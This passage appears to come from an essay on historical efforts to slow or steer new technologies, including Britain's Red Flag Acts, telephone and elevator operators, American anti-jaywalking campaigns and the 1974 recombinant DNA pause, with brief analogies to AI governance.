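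The Acts may have harmed light steam vehicles more than petrol cars. Dunmore told the Lords in 1871 that steam omnibuses had run in Paris at 10 mph and that trials in Edinburgh had also succeeded. A British operator couldn't legally run such a service faster than 4 mph. If the law had been looser, British engineers might have had twenty years' practice at building light road vehicles by the time petrol cars arrived. Nobody can measure that loss, and steam vehicles would still have had to compete with railways and horse-drawn buses.

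The industry still had other problems after repeal. In a paper of February 1900, the motoring MP John Scott Montagu blamed unsound finance and company boards with too few practical motorists. Veteran Car Run quotes him as saying that the patents bought by Harry Lawson, founder of the British Motor Syndicate, were "of little or no value".

Historians disagree about how much the law mattered. Some hold that it stifled the industry until 1896. Others think it was unimportant and attribute the industry's slow start to Britain's cheap coal and efficient steam engines, large engineering firms that stayed out of car-making, and above all manufacturers who cared more about technical quality than about production methods and customers. The dates are consistent with a delay of a few years in the early 1890s, a real setback but a much smaller one than the popular story suggests.

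### What Britain did with the time

Thirty-one years passed between the Red Flag Act and the 1896 Act. If slowing a technology gives society time to prepare, Britain should have had better roads, trained drivers and workable rules by 1896.

Parliament made some progress on paying for roads. Turnpike trusts were closing, so engines increasingly used the roads without paying tolls. In 1878 an MP named Severne, who wanted higher licence fees, said that annual repairs in the Oswestry district had risen from £26 to £500 a mile. The 1878 Act allowed authorities to recover the cost of unusually heavy wear from the people who caused it, and spread half the cost of main roads across each county. Yet in 1896 MPs still worried that country roads and bridges would not bear the new vehicles.

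Britain did less to prepare drivers. The United States had examined and licensed steamboat engineers since 1852, while Britain did not license motorists until the 1903 Act took effect in 1904. No British department took charge of the rules either. When an MP asked for new regulations after a traction engine accident in 1883, Sir Charles Dilke, president of the Local Government Board, answered that the Acts gave the board no power to make any, according to Hansard. The 1896 Act gave the board that power for light vehicles. While Parliament was considering that Act, MPs were still arguing about whether to write a speed limit into the law, and Hansard records one of them pointing out that country roads had sharp corners.

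The clearest adaptation was among horses, which got used to the engines through exposure. Wykeham Martin, an MP, said in 1865 that engines had used the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without an accident, and that horses soon grew accustomed to them. By 1873 even witnesses who opposed road engines admitted to the select committee that horses adapted. The restrictions may have slowed the adaptation by keeping engines rare, and the flag frightened some horses.

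The 1865 Act had an end date, so it is a poor example of open-ended friction (a deliberate obstacle or delay placed between a technology and its use). But nobody had to show that its limits still made sense before Parliament renewed it. Nobody had said what the extra time was for either, which anyone proposing to slow AI also has to explain. A useful review would have needed a body to collect evidence on accidents and road damage, a stated condition for lifting each restriction, and a check on whether the law still covered the right machines. The first car arrived in 1888, but it was 1895 before a minister introduced a bill to exempt such vehicles.

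Parliament also set the Motor Car Act of 1903 to expire at the end of 1906. But it kept renewing the Act, and the 20 mph limit remained in force until a new road traffic law replaced it at the end of 1930.

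## Telephones and elevators: operators hired to work the machine for the public

The Red Flag Act made engine owners pay somebody to walk ahead of the machine. American telephone companies and the owners of tall buildings also paid people, mostly for their own business reasons, to operate machines for the public. Callers told a switchboard operator whom they wanted to reach, and passengers told an elevator operator which floor they wanted. Both roles survived for decades after inventors had built machines that the public could use without an operator.

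### What switchboard operators did

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most of the country's telephone service through regional subsidiaries. The lines in each area met at an exchange, where operators joined them by hand. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, describe how this worked in a large city:

1. A light came on at the switchboard to show that a caller was waiting.
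2. An "A" operator answered, and the caller gave the name of an exchange and a four-digit number.
3. The "A" operator usually passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection.
4. The "A" operator monitored the call, noted how long it lasted and wrote a ticket for the bill.

At busy times an "A" operator connected 200 to 300 calls an hour, and a "B" operator connected 800 to 1,000, or roughly one every four seconds. Other operators looked up numbers, set up long-distance calls, or helped people who had a wrong number or a faulty line. In a small town one person might do several of these jobs.

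Operators had to connect and time calls, but they also had to help callers patiently, and companies hired for both. The qualities employers wanted included good eyesight, quick arithmetic and legible handwriting, along with a pleasing voice, courtesy and a temperament "not easily ruffled by irritable customers", according to a 1946 government report quoted in *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024). By 1910 nearly all operators were women, most of them young, and AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940.

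Telephone operators' work became less personal before the job itself declined. According to Conversable Economist's *Telephone Switchboard Operators Rise and Fall* (2020), operators had largely lost the personal touch by 1950, when their main skill was handling several hundred connections an hour.

### Callers who wouldn't keep to business

Telephone companies also tried to shape what callers did once they were connected. The sociologist Claude Fischer, who wrote *America Calling*, argues that the companies misunderstood their product. Fischer (1990) found that promoters saw the telephone as a descendant of the telegraph and assumed people would use it the same way. Because telegraph customers kept messages short, companies advertised the telephone for urgent news and grocery orders and told callers to be businesslike, as *The Engines of Our Ingenuity* recounts. They wanted callers to speak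 clearly, keep it brief and think of others, because a muddled or rambling call tied up the equipment.

Many callers ignored the rules. Smithsonian Magazine describes a 1909 survey in which a telephone company manager classed 30% of calls as "idle gossip" lasting 7.5 minutes on average. The figure comes from one manager who disliked chatter, so it isn't a reliable national estimate, but it shows that people were already socialising by telephone while the industry discouraged it.

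Bicchieri's account of norms suggests why the companies failed. A friend who was enjoying the conversation didn't disapprove when a caller chatted for too long, and the manager who did wasn't on the line.

The companies eventually realised that they could make money from sociable calls, and by the 1920s they were advertising the telephone as a way to keep in touch. Fischer credits consumers alone with making the telephone a sociable device, and a *Book Review* of *America Calling* notes that he supports the argument with industry documents, advertisements and statistics. Consumers do seem to have started the habit on their own, since the companies had tried to steer them away from it, but the later advertising may well have helped it spread.

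### Why AT&T took thirty years to start automating

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first mechanical switching system in 1889. The story goes that the local operator was married to a rival undertaker and was diverting Strowger's calls. In the later version with a dial, each turn sent pulses that moved a series of selectors at the exchange until the right two lines were connected. Some independent telephone companies adopted the system, especially in rural areas where it was hard to staff a switchboard all night. AT&T's first dial exchange opened in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and its last manual one, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in June 1978.

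At first AT&T had a good reason to delay automation. Its tests in the early 1900s found that automatic equipment neither saved much money nor improved the service, because human operators were already fast and accurate. The equipment took more than a decade to catch up.

Operators then became more expensive as the network grew. A network with *n* telephones has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs of callers, so 1,000 telephones have 499,500 pairs and 45,000 have just over a billion. Operators in large cities had to learn more exchange names, reach more positions on the switchboard and pass calls through more colleagues. According to a 1930 company document, AT&T would need most of the available young women within a few years if growth continued at the same rate.

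Operators were also hard to replace because they timed calls, wrote bills and helped confused callers, so replacing the switchboard meant changing much of the business around it. Feigenbaum and Gross list new telephones, new directories, different accounting, technicians to maintain the machines and sometimes a new building. Callers also identified each other by exchange names, which a numerical dial couldn't handle. AT&T solved this by putting letters beside the numbers, so a caller who used to ask for "Main 1234" could dial M, A and I (6, 2 and 4) and then 1234.

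In 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended mechanical switching for large cities with several exchanges, where they expected it to cut the number of operators by 70% to 80%. Small exchanges had less to gain, so AT&T left many manual until the equipment improved or the town grew. Only 32% of the company's telephones had dial service by 1930, and 60% by 1940. The Depression slowed the conversion, and wartime limits on copper then stopped nearly all of it.

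AT&T was a regulated monopoly with a capped return on capital, so it might have had little reason to cut costs, which could also explain the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross make a good case that regulation wasn't the main cause. They argue that it favoured the machines, because AT&T could use the investment to justify higher charges. A competitor might still have pushed the company to move faster.

### Teaching the public to dial

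An exchange typically needed two to three years to prepare for dial service, including time to get regulators' approval and distribute the new telephones. The changeover itself took a few minutes. Beforehand, companies explained dialling in newspapers, on the radio and in short films at the cinema, and demonstrated it in person.

Some customers resented having to do the operator's work, and few benefited much. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone, and they found that companies typically raised their charges when they switched to dialling.

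Dialling caught on anyway, though the rules against gossip had not. A company could do little about a long conversation between friends, but it could replace the equipment that connected them. In smaller cities it usually converted everyone at once, so customers didn't have to wait for their neighbours to change first. This is a clear case of steering, but weaker evidence that the lessons helped, because most customers had to learn to dial whether or not the films were any good.

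Operators had made that change easier. For decades, somebody who knew nothing about telephones could use one by asking a person for help, so by the time dials arrived, callers only had to learn one new step. In hindsight, the operator was a temporary role that helped the public move to a new machine, but AT&T had designed its telephones, directories and bills on the assumption that operators would stay. On a much smaller scale, exchanges did plan some temporary jobs, hiring operators for the last months before a conversion. People who design new roles, such as that of evaluators placed inside AI companies, can decide from the start whether those roles should end and what will happen to the people in them.

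### What happened to the operators

In 1920 telephone operators made up about 2% of all working women in the United States, and about 4% of young, white, American-born working women. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so many more women held the job at some point in their lives. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point between 1910 and 1940.

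They studied the change to dial service by comparing cities that converted at different times. Their main sample contained 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which converted by 1940. The timing depended mostly on a city's size, which they controlled for, but it was partly arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not convert until March 1939. When a city converted, its number of young operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

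To find out what became of the women already in the job, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow them from one census to the next, even though many had married and changed their names. They used family trees that amateur genealogists had built online, and traced about 27,000 operators over ten years. They then compared these women with working neighbours of a similar age and background, in cities that converted and cities that didn't. The table gives the estimated effect of a conversion, in percentage points, on where operators were at the next census:

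| Outcome at the next census | All ages | Aged 16–20 at the start | Aged 21–25 | Aged 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone company operator | −8.7 | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
| Working at all | −4.2 | −4.1 | −2.6 | −6.6 |
| In a lower-paying occupation, if still working | +10.5 | +7.4 | +12.5 | +9.0 |

The fall in employment among women aged 21 to 25 could be due to chance. Most operators would have left within ten years anyway, so the effects may look small for the loss of a whole line of work. A conversion cut the share who stayed in the job by about a third. The women over 25, who were the most likely to have made a career of it, were also the most likely to stop working altogether.

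A government survey covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. After a year, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had jobs elsewhere (in shops, offices and factories, or at private switchboards), and 27 were in neither group. Many had been unemployed for a time and were now earning less. The companies had anticipated the problem and asked local businesses to help find work for the operators, but the help didn't reach everyone.

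The next group of young women did better. After a conversion, the share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who had jobs changed by just 0.03 percentage points from an average of about 40%. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in secretarial work by 0.5. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some doctors and lawyers may have wanted stenographers all along but couldn't compete with the telephone company for staff.

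The near-zero estimate for this group is less certain than it looks. Conversions removed operator jobs equal to about 0.7% of all women in the age group, and Feigenbaum and Gross can't quite rule out an equally large fall in employment, even at the loose 10% significance level. Growth in other jobs makes such a fall less likely. They found no clear drop in wages, but couldn't exclude a change of 10% in either direction. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after conversions.

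The finding also applies only partly to AI. Dial telephones replaced one kind of office worker while employers wanted more typists and secretaries. A technology that could also do typing and secretarial work would leave displaced workers with fewer jobs to move into.

### Elevators without drivers

Elevator operators did a similar mixture of work. They closed the doors, moved a lever to start the car, slowed near the right floor and tried to stop level with it, because a gap between the car and the floor could be dangerous. They also announced floors, decided when the car was full and held the door for latecomers.

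Fox News' *Machines Have Only Completely Stolen One US Occupation Since 1950* dates the automatic elevator to 1900 and says that Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable in one. The elevator historian Lee Gray, quoted in Gizmodo, describes people who stepped into an elevator with no operator, looked around and "walked right back out" to find one. These accounts make the distrust believable but don't show that it caused a fifty-year delay. Cost and engineering had held back the dial telephone, and they may have held back the automatic elevator too.

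Manufacturers replaced the technical part of the job with push buttons, automatic stopping and safety bumpers, but the operator's presence was harder to replace. *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (Realtime1960s, 1963) reports that in November 1963 some young women in New York refused to board an empty elevator and waited until about six other people were inside. If they feared being alone with a stranger, safer machinery would not have reassured them. Elevators now have alarm buttons and telephones that let passengers call someone, which restores a little of what the operator provided.

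### The New York strike of 1945

On 24 September 1945, elevator operators in Manhattan's office buildings went on strike, together with doormen, porters and maintenance workers. Freeman (2021), in *Working Class New York*, puts the number of strikers at 15,000 and the number of people kept from work at more than 1.5 million. Timaru Herald's *Liftmen Strike* (1945) reported office workers climbing the stairs of the Empire State Building, where 72 elevators normally ran. Mail deliveries stopped, and the estimated loss to the economy was $100 million. (*Gizmodo* gives this as lost taxes, but Freeman says that federal tax collections fell by $8 million a day.)

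The 1.5 million people who stayed out of work included a quarter of a million garment workers who refused to cross the picket lines, so the elevators alone kept out fewer than 1.5 million. Parziale (2021) sees the garment workers' solidarity as central to the strike.

The strike lasted six days and ended with an arbitrator imposing terms that favoured the workers. *Our History*, by the operators' union SEIU 32BJ, adds that the settlement included a ten-year peace agreement and a policy against discrimination.

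The strike may not have caused the switch to driverless elevators, though popular accounts often date the switch to it. It did show owners how much they depended on their operators, and the union's president said in 1963 that the number of elevator men in New York had fallen from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000. But 35,000 men still had the job five years after the strike, and the peace agreement should have made owners less worried about another one. To show that the strike caused the change, a historian would need to compare New York with similar cities that had no strike.

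Feigenbaum and Gross made that sort of comparison for telephones. Cities whose operators had formed a union by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to convert to dial by 1940, but a past strike had no clear effect and population explained far more. Elevators may have been different, since an elevator strike could close a whole business district, but the telephone evidence is a reason to doubt that one week of striking in 1945 decided the switch to automatic elevators.

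### One occupation out of 271

The job of elevator operator eventually disappeared more completely than that of telephone operator. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 census to 2010 and concluded that elevator operator was the only one that disappeared largely because of automation. Others disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because a new technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators.

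The finding holds up, but it is narrower than the headlines suggest. It depends on Bessen's judgement about why each occupation disappeared, and it counts only those that disappeared entirely. Automating part of a job can increase the number of people employed to do it. In the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew because cheaper cloth sold so well. Elevator operators couldn't benefit in this way, because once elevators ran without them, more passengers didn't create more jobs for operators.

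Bessen's count doesn't include telephone operators, because some were still working in 2010. Once callers could dial local numbers themselves, they still needed operators for long-distance calls, directory enquiries and emergencies. In 1940, after two decades of conversion to dial, the telephone industry still employed about 153,000 operators, more than in 1920. But a young woman looking for her first job was much less likely to find it there. Operators were older than in 1920, and only 28% were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, down from 68%.

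## Cars in American cities: how crossing the street became an offence

In the 1920s, American car makers, dealers and motor clubs told people how to cross the street. They had more success than American telephone companies, whose instructions not to gossip many callers ignored. The historian Peter Norton argues in *Street Rivals* that the motoring groups, which called themselves "motordom", helped change the norm for who could use the street. In 1910 most people thought streets were open to everyone, but by 1930 most agreed that busy streets were for vehicles and that pedestrians should keep to the crossings. Norton draws on the social construction of technology to argue that people had to change their idea of what a street was for before engineers could rebuild it for cars.

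### Who the street belonged to in 1910

Americans used to walk in the street, let their children play there and cross wherever they liked. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* mentions a 1914 safety campaign in Rome, New York, that asked people not to manicure their nails on the streetcar tracks. Most people, including many motorists, thought that anyone who drove faster than a horse-drawn vehicle was solely responsible for the consequences. This was a problem for car owners, who had bought their cars largely for speed.

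The courts generally sided with pedestrians. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down a rule in Joliet that made pedestrians use crosswalks or cross at right angles. In 1923 a New York traffic judge said that driving was a privilege, which the state could restrict or withdraw. A safety expert of the time said juries "almost invariably" gave pedestrians the benefit of the doubt. For a while, New York's police arrested small boys for playing in busy streets, but they stopped because the arrests frightened the boys and angered their parents.

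Legislators tried to hold cars to the speed of horses, much as Britain's Red Flag law had done with steam engines. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was 10 mph. Indiana's was 8 mph that year and had risen only to 10 by 1919. Police could hardly enforce such limits.

Norton estimates that traffic accidents killed more than 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. In cities, about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians. Local safety campaigns displayed posters of mothers holding limp children, and bereaved parents dedicated public monuments. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned colleagues in 1920 that such publicity could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars. His solution was to persuade people that streets were made for vehicles.

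### The Cincinnati vote of 1923

Cincinnati came close to imposing the restriction that Hayes feared. In June 1922 a committee led by a lawyer, Eli Frankenstein, announced a petition to require every car in the city to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 mph. About 42,000 people signed, more than a tenth of the population, which was enough to put the proposal on the ballot. When the magazine *American City* surveyed police chiefs a few years later, 318 wanted compulsory governors and 161 did not, though the limits they suggested averaged about 35 mph.

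Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* describes an unequal campaign over an ordinance requiring speed governors on cars. Walter Pentlarge, a manufacturer who had hit a four-year-old boy while driving in 1915, supplied the supporters' entire budget of $1,392.66. The opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 people and companies, and won over the Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council. They warned in full-page advertisements that the ordinance would build "a wall around the city", because visitors could not drive in without a governor, and pointed out that a driver could defeat the device by coasting downhill in neutral.

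On 6 November 1923, the ordinance lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012. It won 13% of the vote, and got a third as many votes as its supporters had collected signatures. Some people may have signed just to let the city decide, and others may have changed their minds or stayed at home. The advertising probably persuaded some of them, but nobody measured opinion before the campaign, so we can't say how many. The ordinance also had faults that could lead a voter who wanted safer streets to reject it.

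Norton argues that the vote frightened the car industry even though the industry won it. Until then, local car businesses had usually supported safety campaigns, including ones that blamed drivers. A month after the vote, the safety expert Charles Price told the industry that the accident problem was "still in the formative stage" and needed some group to take the lead. George Graham of the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce (NACC), which represented every major car maker except Ford, took up the challenge.

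### Making pedestrians look foolish

A "jay" was an unsophisticated person from the country, and a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Norton's earliest example of the word dates from 1909. At first people also used it for walkers who got in the way of other walkers, but by 1913 it more often meant a pedestrian who wandered in front of traffic. It was a harsh insult, and when New York's police commissioner applied it in 1915 to anyone who crossed in the middle of a block, the *New York Times* called it "a truly shocking name".

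Safety campaigns spread the word through public embarrassment, in several cities well before the Cincinnati vote:

- In Syracuse in 1913, a man dressed as Santa Claus shouted at careless pedestrians through a megaphone.
- In San Francisco in 1920, campaigners pulled pedestrians into mock outdoor courtrooms and lectured them in front of a crowd.
- In Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1921, Boy Scouts gave offenders cards explaining that cutting corners had been "permissible when traffic was horse-drawn" but was now dangerous. Campaigners in New York handed out 600,000 cards two years later.
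- In a New York parade around 1924, a clown played a jaywalker while a slow Model T drove into him again and again.
- In Detroit in 1925, 1,300 schoolchildren watched a student jury convict a twelve-year-old of jaywalking and sentence the child to a week of washing blackboards.

Not everyone accepted this. A Michigan couple collected about 15 of the scouts' cards by crossing everywhere except at the crosswalks. Other people tried to popularise "jay driver" for reckless motorists. In 1922 the American Automobile Association (AAA) offered a $25 prize for a similar insult, but it did little to promote the winner, "flivverboob", and neither term caught on. Norton says this was partly because nobody as powerful as the car industry promoted them. "Jay driver" was also a poor fit, because a car made its owner seem modern and worldly, however badly they drove.

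Graham wanted newspapers to change how they assigned blame, and the NACC set up an accident news service in 1924. It worked like this:

1. The NACC gave newspapers blank accident forms.
2. Reporters filled in the details of each accident and returned the forms.
3. The NACC decided from the forms who had been at fault and compiled the statistics.
4. It sent the statistics back to the newspapers, with its own advice on preventing accidents.

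Before any forms had come back, Graham was telling people that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. The NACC's figures therefore can't count as independent evidence, any more than certificates from boiler inspectors paid by boat owners. The Chicago Motor Club bought space in the *Chicago Tribune* to publish its own figures, and it blamed reckless pedestrians for "almost 90%" of the collisions between cars and people. AI companies that classify their own incidents will face the same suspicion unless someone else can check the reports.

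In November 1924 Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, noticed that it had become fashionable to blame 70% to 90% of accidents on jaywalking, and he suspected that the industry was hiding its own shortcomings. To check whether coverage had changed, Norton searched five large newspapers for any form of the word "jaywalking". He found 119 articles from all years through 1922, and 124 from 1924 alone.

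The count supports Cobb's impression that something changed quickly, but it is weak evidence that the accident forms caused the change. The five newspapers averaged only about 25 articles each in 1924, and some of those may have been complaints about the word. One of the five was the *Los Angeles Times*, and Los Angeles adopted strict new pedestrian rules that November. A better test would compare newspapers that used the NACC's forms with similar newspapers that didn't.

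### How Los Angeles did it

Los Angeles police had already ordered people not to cross intersections diagonally, with no apparent effect. The Automobile Club of Southern California then painted crossings at its own expense and put up signs prohibiting "jay walking", a term the city's traffic code didn't contain. Pedestrians largely ignored the crossings and signs too.

In 1922 the club joined other groups with an interest in traffic to form the Los Angeles Traffic Commission. Electric railway companies had representatives on it, but car interests dominated, and its president, Paul Hoffman, was the top regional salesman for the car maker Studebaker. In July 1924 the commission hired Miller McClintock, a 29-year-old former English teacher who was writing a Harvard doctorate on city traffic. He drafted an ordinance, the city council approved it in November, and it took effect in January 1925.

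The ordinance required pedestrians on downtown streets to stay within crosswalks and obey traffic signals. Where there was no signal, they could raise a hand to make oncoming cars stop. McClintock defended the restrictions by saying that the old common-law rule, which gave everyone equal rights in the roadway, had to give way to "the requirements of modern transportation".

The automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while the club taught people the rules. E. B. Lefferts, who ran the campaign for the club, distributed leaflets through oil companies and the police. In the last week of the campaign, every radio station in the city broadcast a talk on the rules each night. The club also proposed borrowing money to build tunnels so that children could walk to school under the road. Voters approved the plan, and the club chose the first forty sites. The tunnels protected children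 and, as Lefferts acknowledged, also helped cars move faster.

When enforcement began, police mostly blew whistles at jaywalkers instead of fining them. People nearby turned to look, and most offenders "grinned sheepishly and scuttled back to the curb", the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Police arrested at least two who fought back. After months of warnings, police began to arrest people more often for jaywalking itself. By the winter of 1925–26, a visiting reporter for the *Chicago Tribune* found that pedestrians had learned to obey the signals as drivers did.

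### Why ridicule worked when fines had not

Cities had been painting crosswalks since 1915, but most pedestrians had walked wherever they liked. When police in Kansas City tried to keep people out of the roadway, women hit the officers with parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement. Cincinnati Magazine's *Cincinnati Surrendered To The Automobile When Jaywalking Was Outlawed* reports that the city restricted pedestrians to crosswalks in 1917 but didn't mark where the crosswalks were. A newspaper sent a 12-year-old boy to jaywalk in five places, and he got one polite reprimand.

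Bicchieri's account of norms helps explain the difference. Paint showed people where the city wanted them to cross, but they could see everyone else still crossing in the middle of the block. People who were fined learned that a policeman disapproved. When a whistle blew on a crowded street and bystanders laughed, the offender and each bystander learned that other pedestrians disapproved. The radio talks had prepared the crowd for this, since everyone in it probably knew the rule and knew that the others had heard it too.

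Ridicule also kept the dispute out of court, where judges might have used the common law to question whether the city could restrict pedestrians at all. Washington, DC, used the courts instead in 1925. Its traffic director, M. O. Eldridge, had come from the AAA and wanted to shame jaywalkers, but his deputy objected that officials should protect pedestrians rather than humiliate them. In an apparent compromise, Eldridge dropped the word "jaywalker" and ordered arrests. Police arrested 83 people, of whom 45 appeared in court. The judge found them all guilty but released them on condition that they join a "Careful Walkers' Club".

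In return, Los Angeles offered pedestrians marked crossings, signals and the right to stop cars with a raised hand. Nobody used that right because, as the *Los Angeles Times* put it, "no pedestrian believed" that the cars would stop. The crossings and signals were probably more useful, since they gave people a time and a place to cross without depending on a driver's goodwill.

The evidence that pedestrian control succeeded in Los Angeles is fairly weak. It comes mainly from newspaper reports and from Lefferts, who was promoting the method to other cities. Norton cites no count of how people crossed before and after. Lefferts also admitted that pedestrian control was not hard to sell to a "motor-minded" population. Because the city introduced publicity, signals and ridicule together, and then added arrests, nobody can say how much each contributed. Even so, in the late 1920s car interests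 spread the same techniques across the country with the support of the US Department of Commerce.

### Did the industry cause the change?

Norton rejects an older account in which Americans simply preferred cars. The historian John Rae wrote of a "love affair with the motor vehicle". Scott Bottles, in a study of Los Angeles, concluded that "the public decided" to make driving easier as an alternative to public transport. In the later essay, Norton argues that the change was neither "the choice of a democratic majority" nor the product of a free market.

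The Cincinnati vote is a problem for Norton's argument because a large majority rejected the speed governor, even if a well-funded campaign helped produce that majority. Los Angeles voters also approved the tunnels. Norton concedes that the *Los Angeles Times*, which described jaywalkers as people without the thrift to own a car, may have fairly reflected its readers' views.

Kansas City had an ordinance against jaywalking by 1912 and Cincinnati had one in 1917, years before the industry organised nationally, so city officials could evidently think of restricting pedestrians without the NACC's help. But Cincinnati's ordinance did little to change behaviour, and it also limited cars to 8 mph in the business district. The later campaigns placed much greater demands on pedestrians than on drivers.

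Bottles and Rae also face a problem. Buying a car shows that a person wants to drive, but not that they want other people kept off the road. Most city people in 1920 still got around on foot or by streetcar. Their preferences mattered as much as drivers' did, and many of them wrote to newspapers to complain about cars.

Fear is a third possible explanation, and Norton gives it some weight. Drivers could force people off the road wherever no policeman was present to stop them, and parents taught their children to look both ways. Old habits lasted longest on residential streets, and around 1960 the writer Jane Jacobs was still impressed by the street life of Boston's North End. If the campaigns alone had changed people's minds, habits should have changed more evenly across each city.

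Historians could tell these explanations apart by comparing cities, as Feigenbaum and Gross did for dial telephones. They would need pairs of cities with similar numbers of cars per person, where one had an intense campaign several years before the other. If consumer preference drove the change, pedestrians, judges and newspapers should have shifted as car ownership rose, whenever the campaign took place. If the industry drove it, the shift should have come after the campaign. If fear drove it, the shift should have varied with the volume and speed of traffic on each street.

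Cincinnati's petition sheets and district voting returns, if they survive, might also show whether support collapsed mainly where people owned cars. A collapse in districts with few cars would suggest that the campaign had persuaded people who had little to gain from fast driving.

The available evidence supports Norton's claim that the industry tried to change the norm. Records show who acted, when and with what aims, and most claims of steering are less well documented. The norm might have changed even if the industry had done nothing, because cars were already killing thousands of people a year and somebody would probably have tried to separate them from pedestrians. The industry had more influence over who gave way than over whether this separation happened. Instead of making pedestrians give way, cities might have kept cars slow in crowded streets, as the Cincinnati petitioners wanted.

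### Taking some streets back

By the early 1970s, traffic in the Netherlands was killing more than 3,000 people a year, several hundred of them children. Parents blocked roads in protest, and in 1972 the journalist Vic Langenhoff, whose daughter had died in a collision, named their movement *Stop de Kindermoord* ("Stop the Child Murder"). Unlike the American campaigns, which had shamed pedestrians, it directed shame at drivers and the officials who planned for them.

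Planners and residents in Delft had already begun to redesign residential streets with bends, trees and no separate pavement, to make fast driving difficult. They called such a street a *woonerf*, roughly a "living yard". In 1976 the Dutch government gave it legal status. Pedestrians could use the full width of the road, children could play there, and drivers had to go at walking pace. On these streets, though not on main roads, the law restored much of what an American pedestrian had taken for granted in 1910.

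Dutch road deaths fell below 1,000 a year by the mid-2000s, although people were driving much more. Street design was only one cause. The government also made seat belts compulsory and set alcohol limits for drivers, and cars became safer. Deaths fell in other rich countries too. Still, the *woonerf* shows that a society can partly reverse a norm like this one after half a century, but the Dutch had to rebuild the streets as well as change the law.

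American reformers have mostly changed only the penalties for jaywalking, largely because police enforced them unequally. Disability Rights California's *Racial Justice, Pedestrian Safety Fuel Jaywalking Debate* reports that in 2021 Virginia barred police from stopping a pedestrian just for jaywalking, and Nevada stopped treating it as a misdemeanour. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill in California that year, but UC ITS's *Evaluating the Safety Effects of Decriminalizing Jaywalking on California Streets* reports that he agreed police used minor violations as a pretext to stop people of colour.

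Newsom signed a second bill, the Freedom to Walk Act, in September 2022. The fine had been up to $250 (New York Times, *Soon, Jaywalking Will No Longer Be a Crime in CA*, 2022). Since January 2023, police have been able to ticket pedestrians only when crossing creates an immediate hazard. The old statutes remain in place, and the limit on ticketing lasts only until 2029 (NCJA, *CA Decriminalizes Jaywalking Under Freedom to Walk Act*). Norton thought the Act too modest, complaining that it leaves "plenty of room for police discretion" and doesn't challenge the dominance of cars (Ionescu, *California Jaywalking Law a Step in Right Direction*, 2022).

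The New York City Council went further with *Local Law No. 98* (2024), which lets people cross outside a crosswalk or against the light (Marcelo, *Crossing against the light?*, 2024). CBS News reported that the law would take effect in February 2025. The police had rarely enforced the old rule. The Council's *Decriminalizing Everyday Behavior* counts 867 summonses in 2024, in a city of more than 8 million people, and 93% went to Black or Hispanic people.

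Opponents warned that more pedestrians would die, but the available figures show no such rise:

| Place | Change took effect | Pedestrian deaths the year before | Pedestrian deaths in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2023 | 1,208 | 1,057 |
| New York City | February 2025 | 122 | 111 |

The California figures come from a blog, Market Urbanism, and the New York figures from *Traffic Deaths Reach All-time Low* (2026), a statement by the city's transportation department (NYC DOT). The fall in New York continued into the first half of 2026, with 46 pedestrian deaths compared with 53 a year earlier, according to NYC DOT's *Vision Zero* (2026). The city council's analysis also found no clear evidence that crashes increased in Denver or Virginia Beach after similar changes.

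None of this proves that the repeals were harmless, let alone that they saved lives. Deaths vary from year to year, and New York was also redesigning streets and catching more dangerous drivers, which the city credits for the improvement. Measuring the effect of the repeals would require comparing these places with similar ones that kept their penalties. *Jaywalking in California* (Santos, Lutzker and Griswold, 2026) recommends monitoring the effect of the California law, but its data end in 2022, before the law took effect.

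Jaywalking reform may have little effect on pedestrian safety, because a penalty that police rarely impose can't deter many people. Streetsblog USA's *These U.S. Communities Are Making Safety Progress After Jaywalking Reform* (2022) found that pedestrian deaths and injuries in Virginia were fairly typical in 2021. One interviewee thought that most Virginians probably didn't know the law had changed.

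## Genetic engineering: a pause agreed by scientists, then safety committees

Steamboats and cars had killed many people before Americans settled on rules for them. In July 1974, when genetic engineering had no known victims, eleven American scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments. The pause lasted about seven months. National guidelines followed, along with safety committees at the institutions that did the research, and those committees still exist.

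Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from two sources, often different species, and joining the pieces. They then put it into a living cell, usually a bacterium, and the cell copies the DNA whenever it divides.

### The letter of July 1974

Most researchers used *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium. Some of its strains live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. The researchers feared that an altered strain might escape and spread antibiotic resistance, a toxin or DNA from a tumour virus. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* traces this fear to a tumour-virus experiment that the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning, and to a colleague's objection to it.

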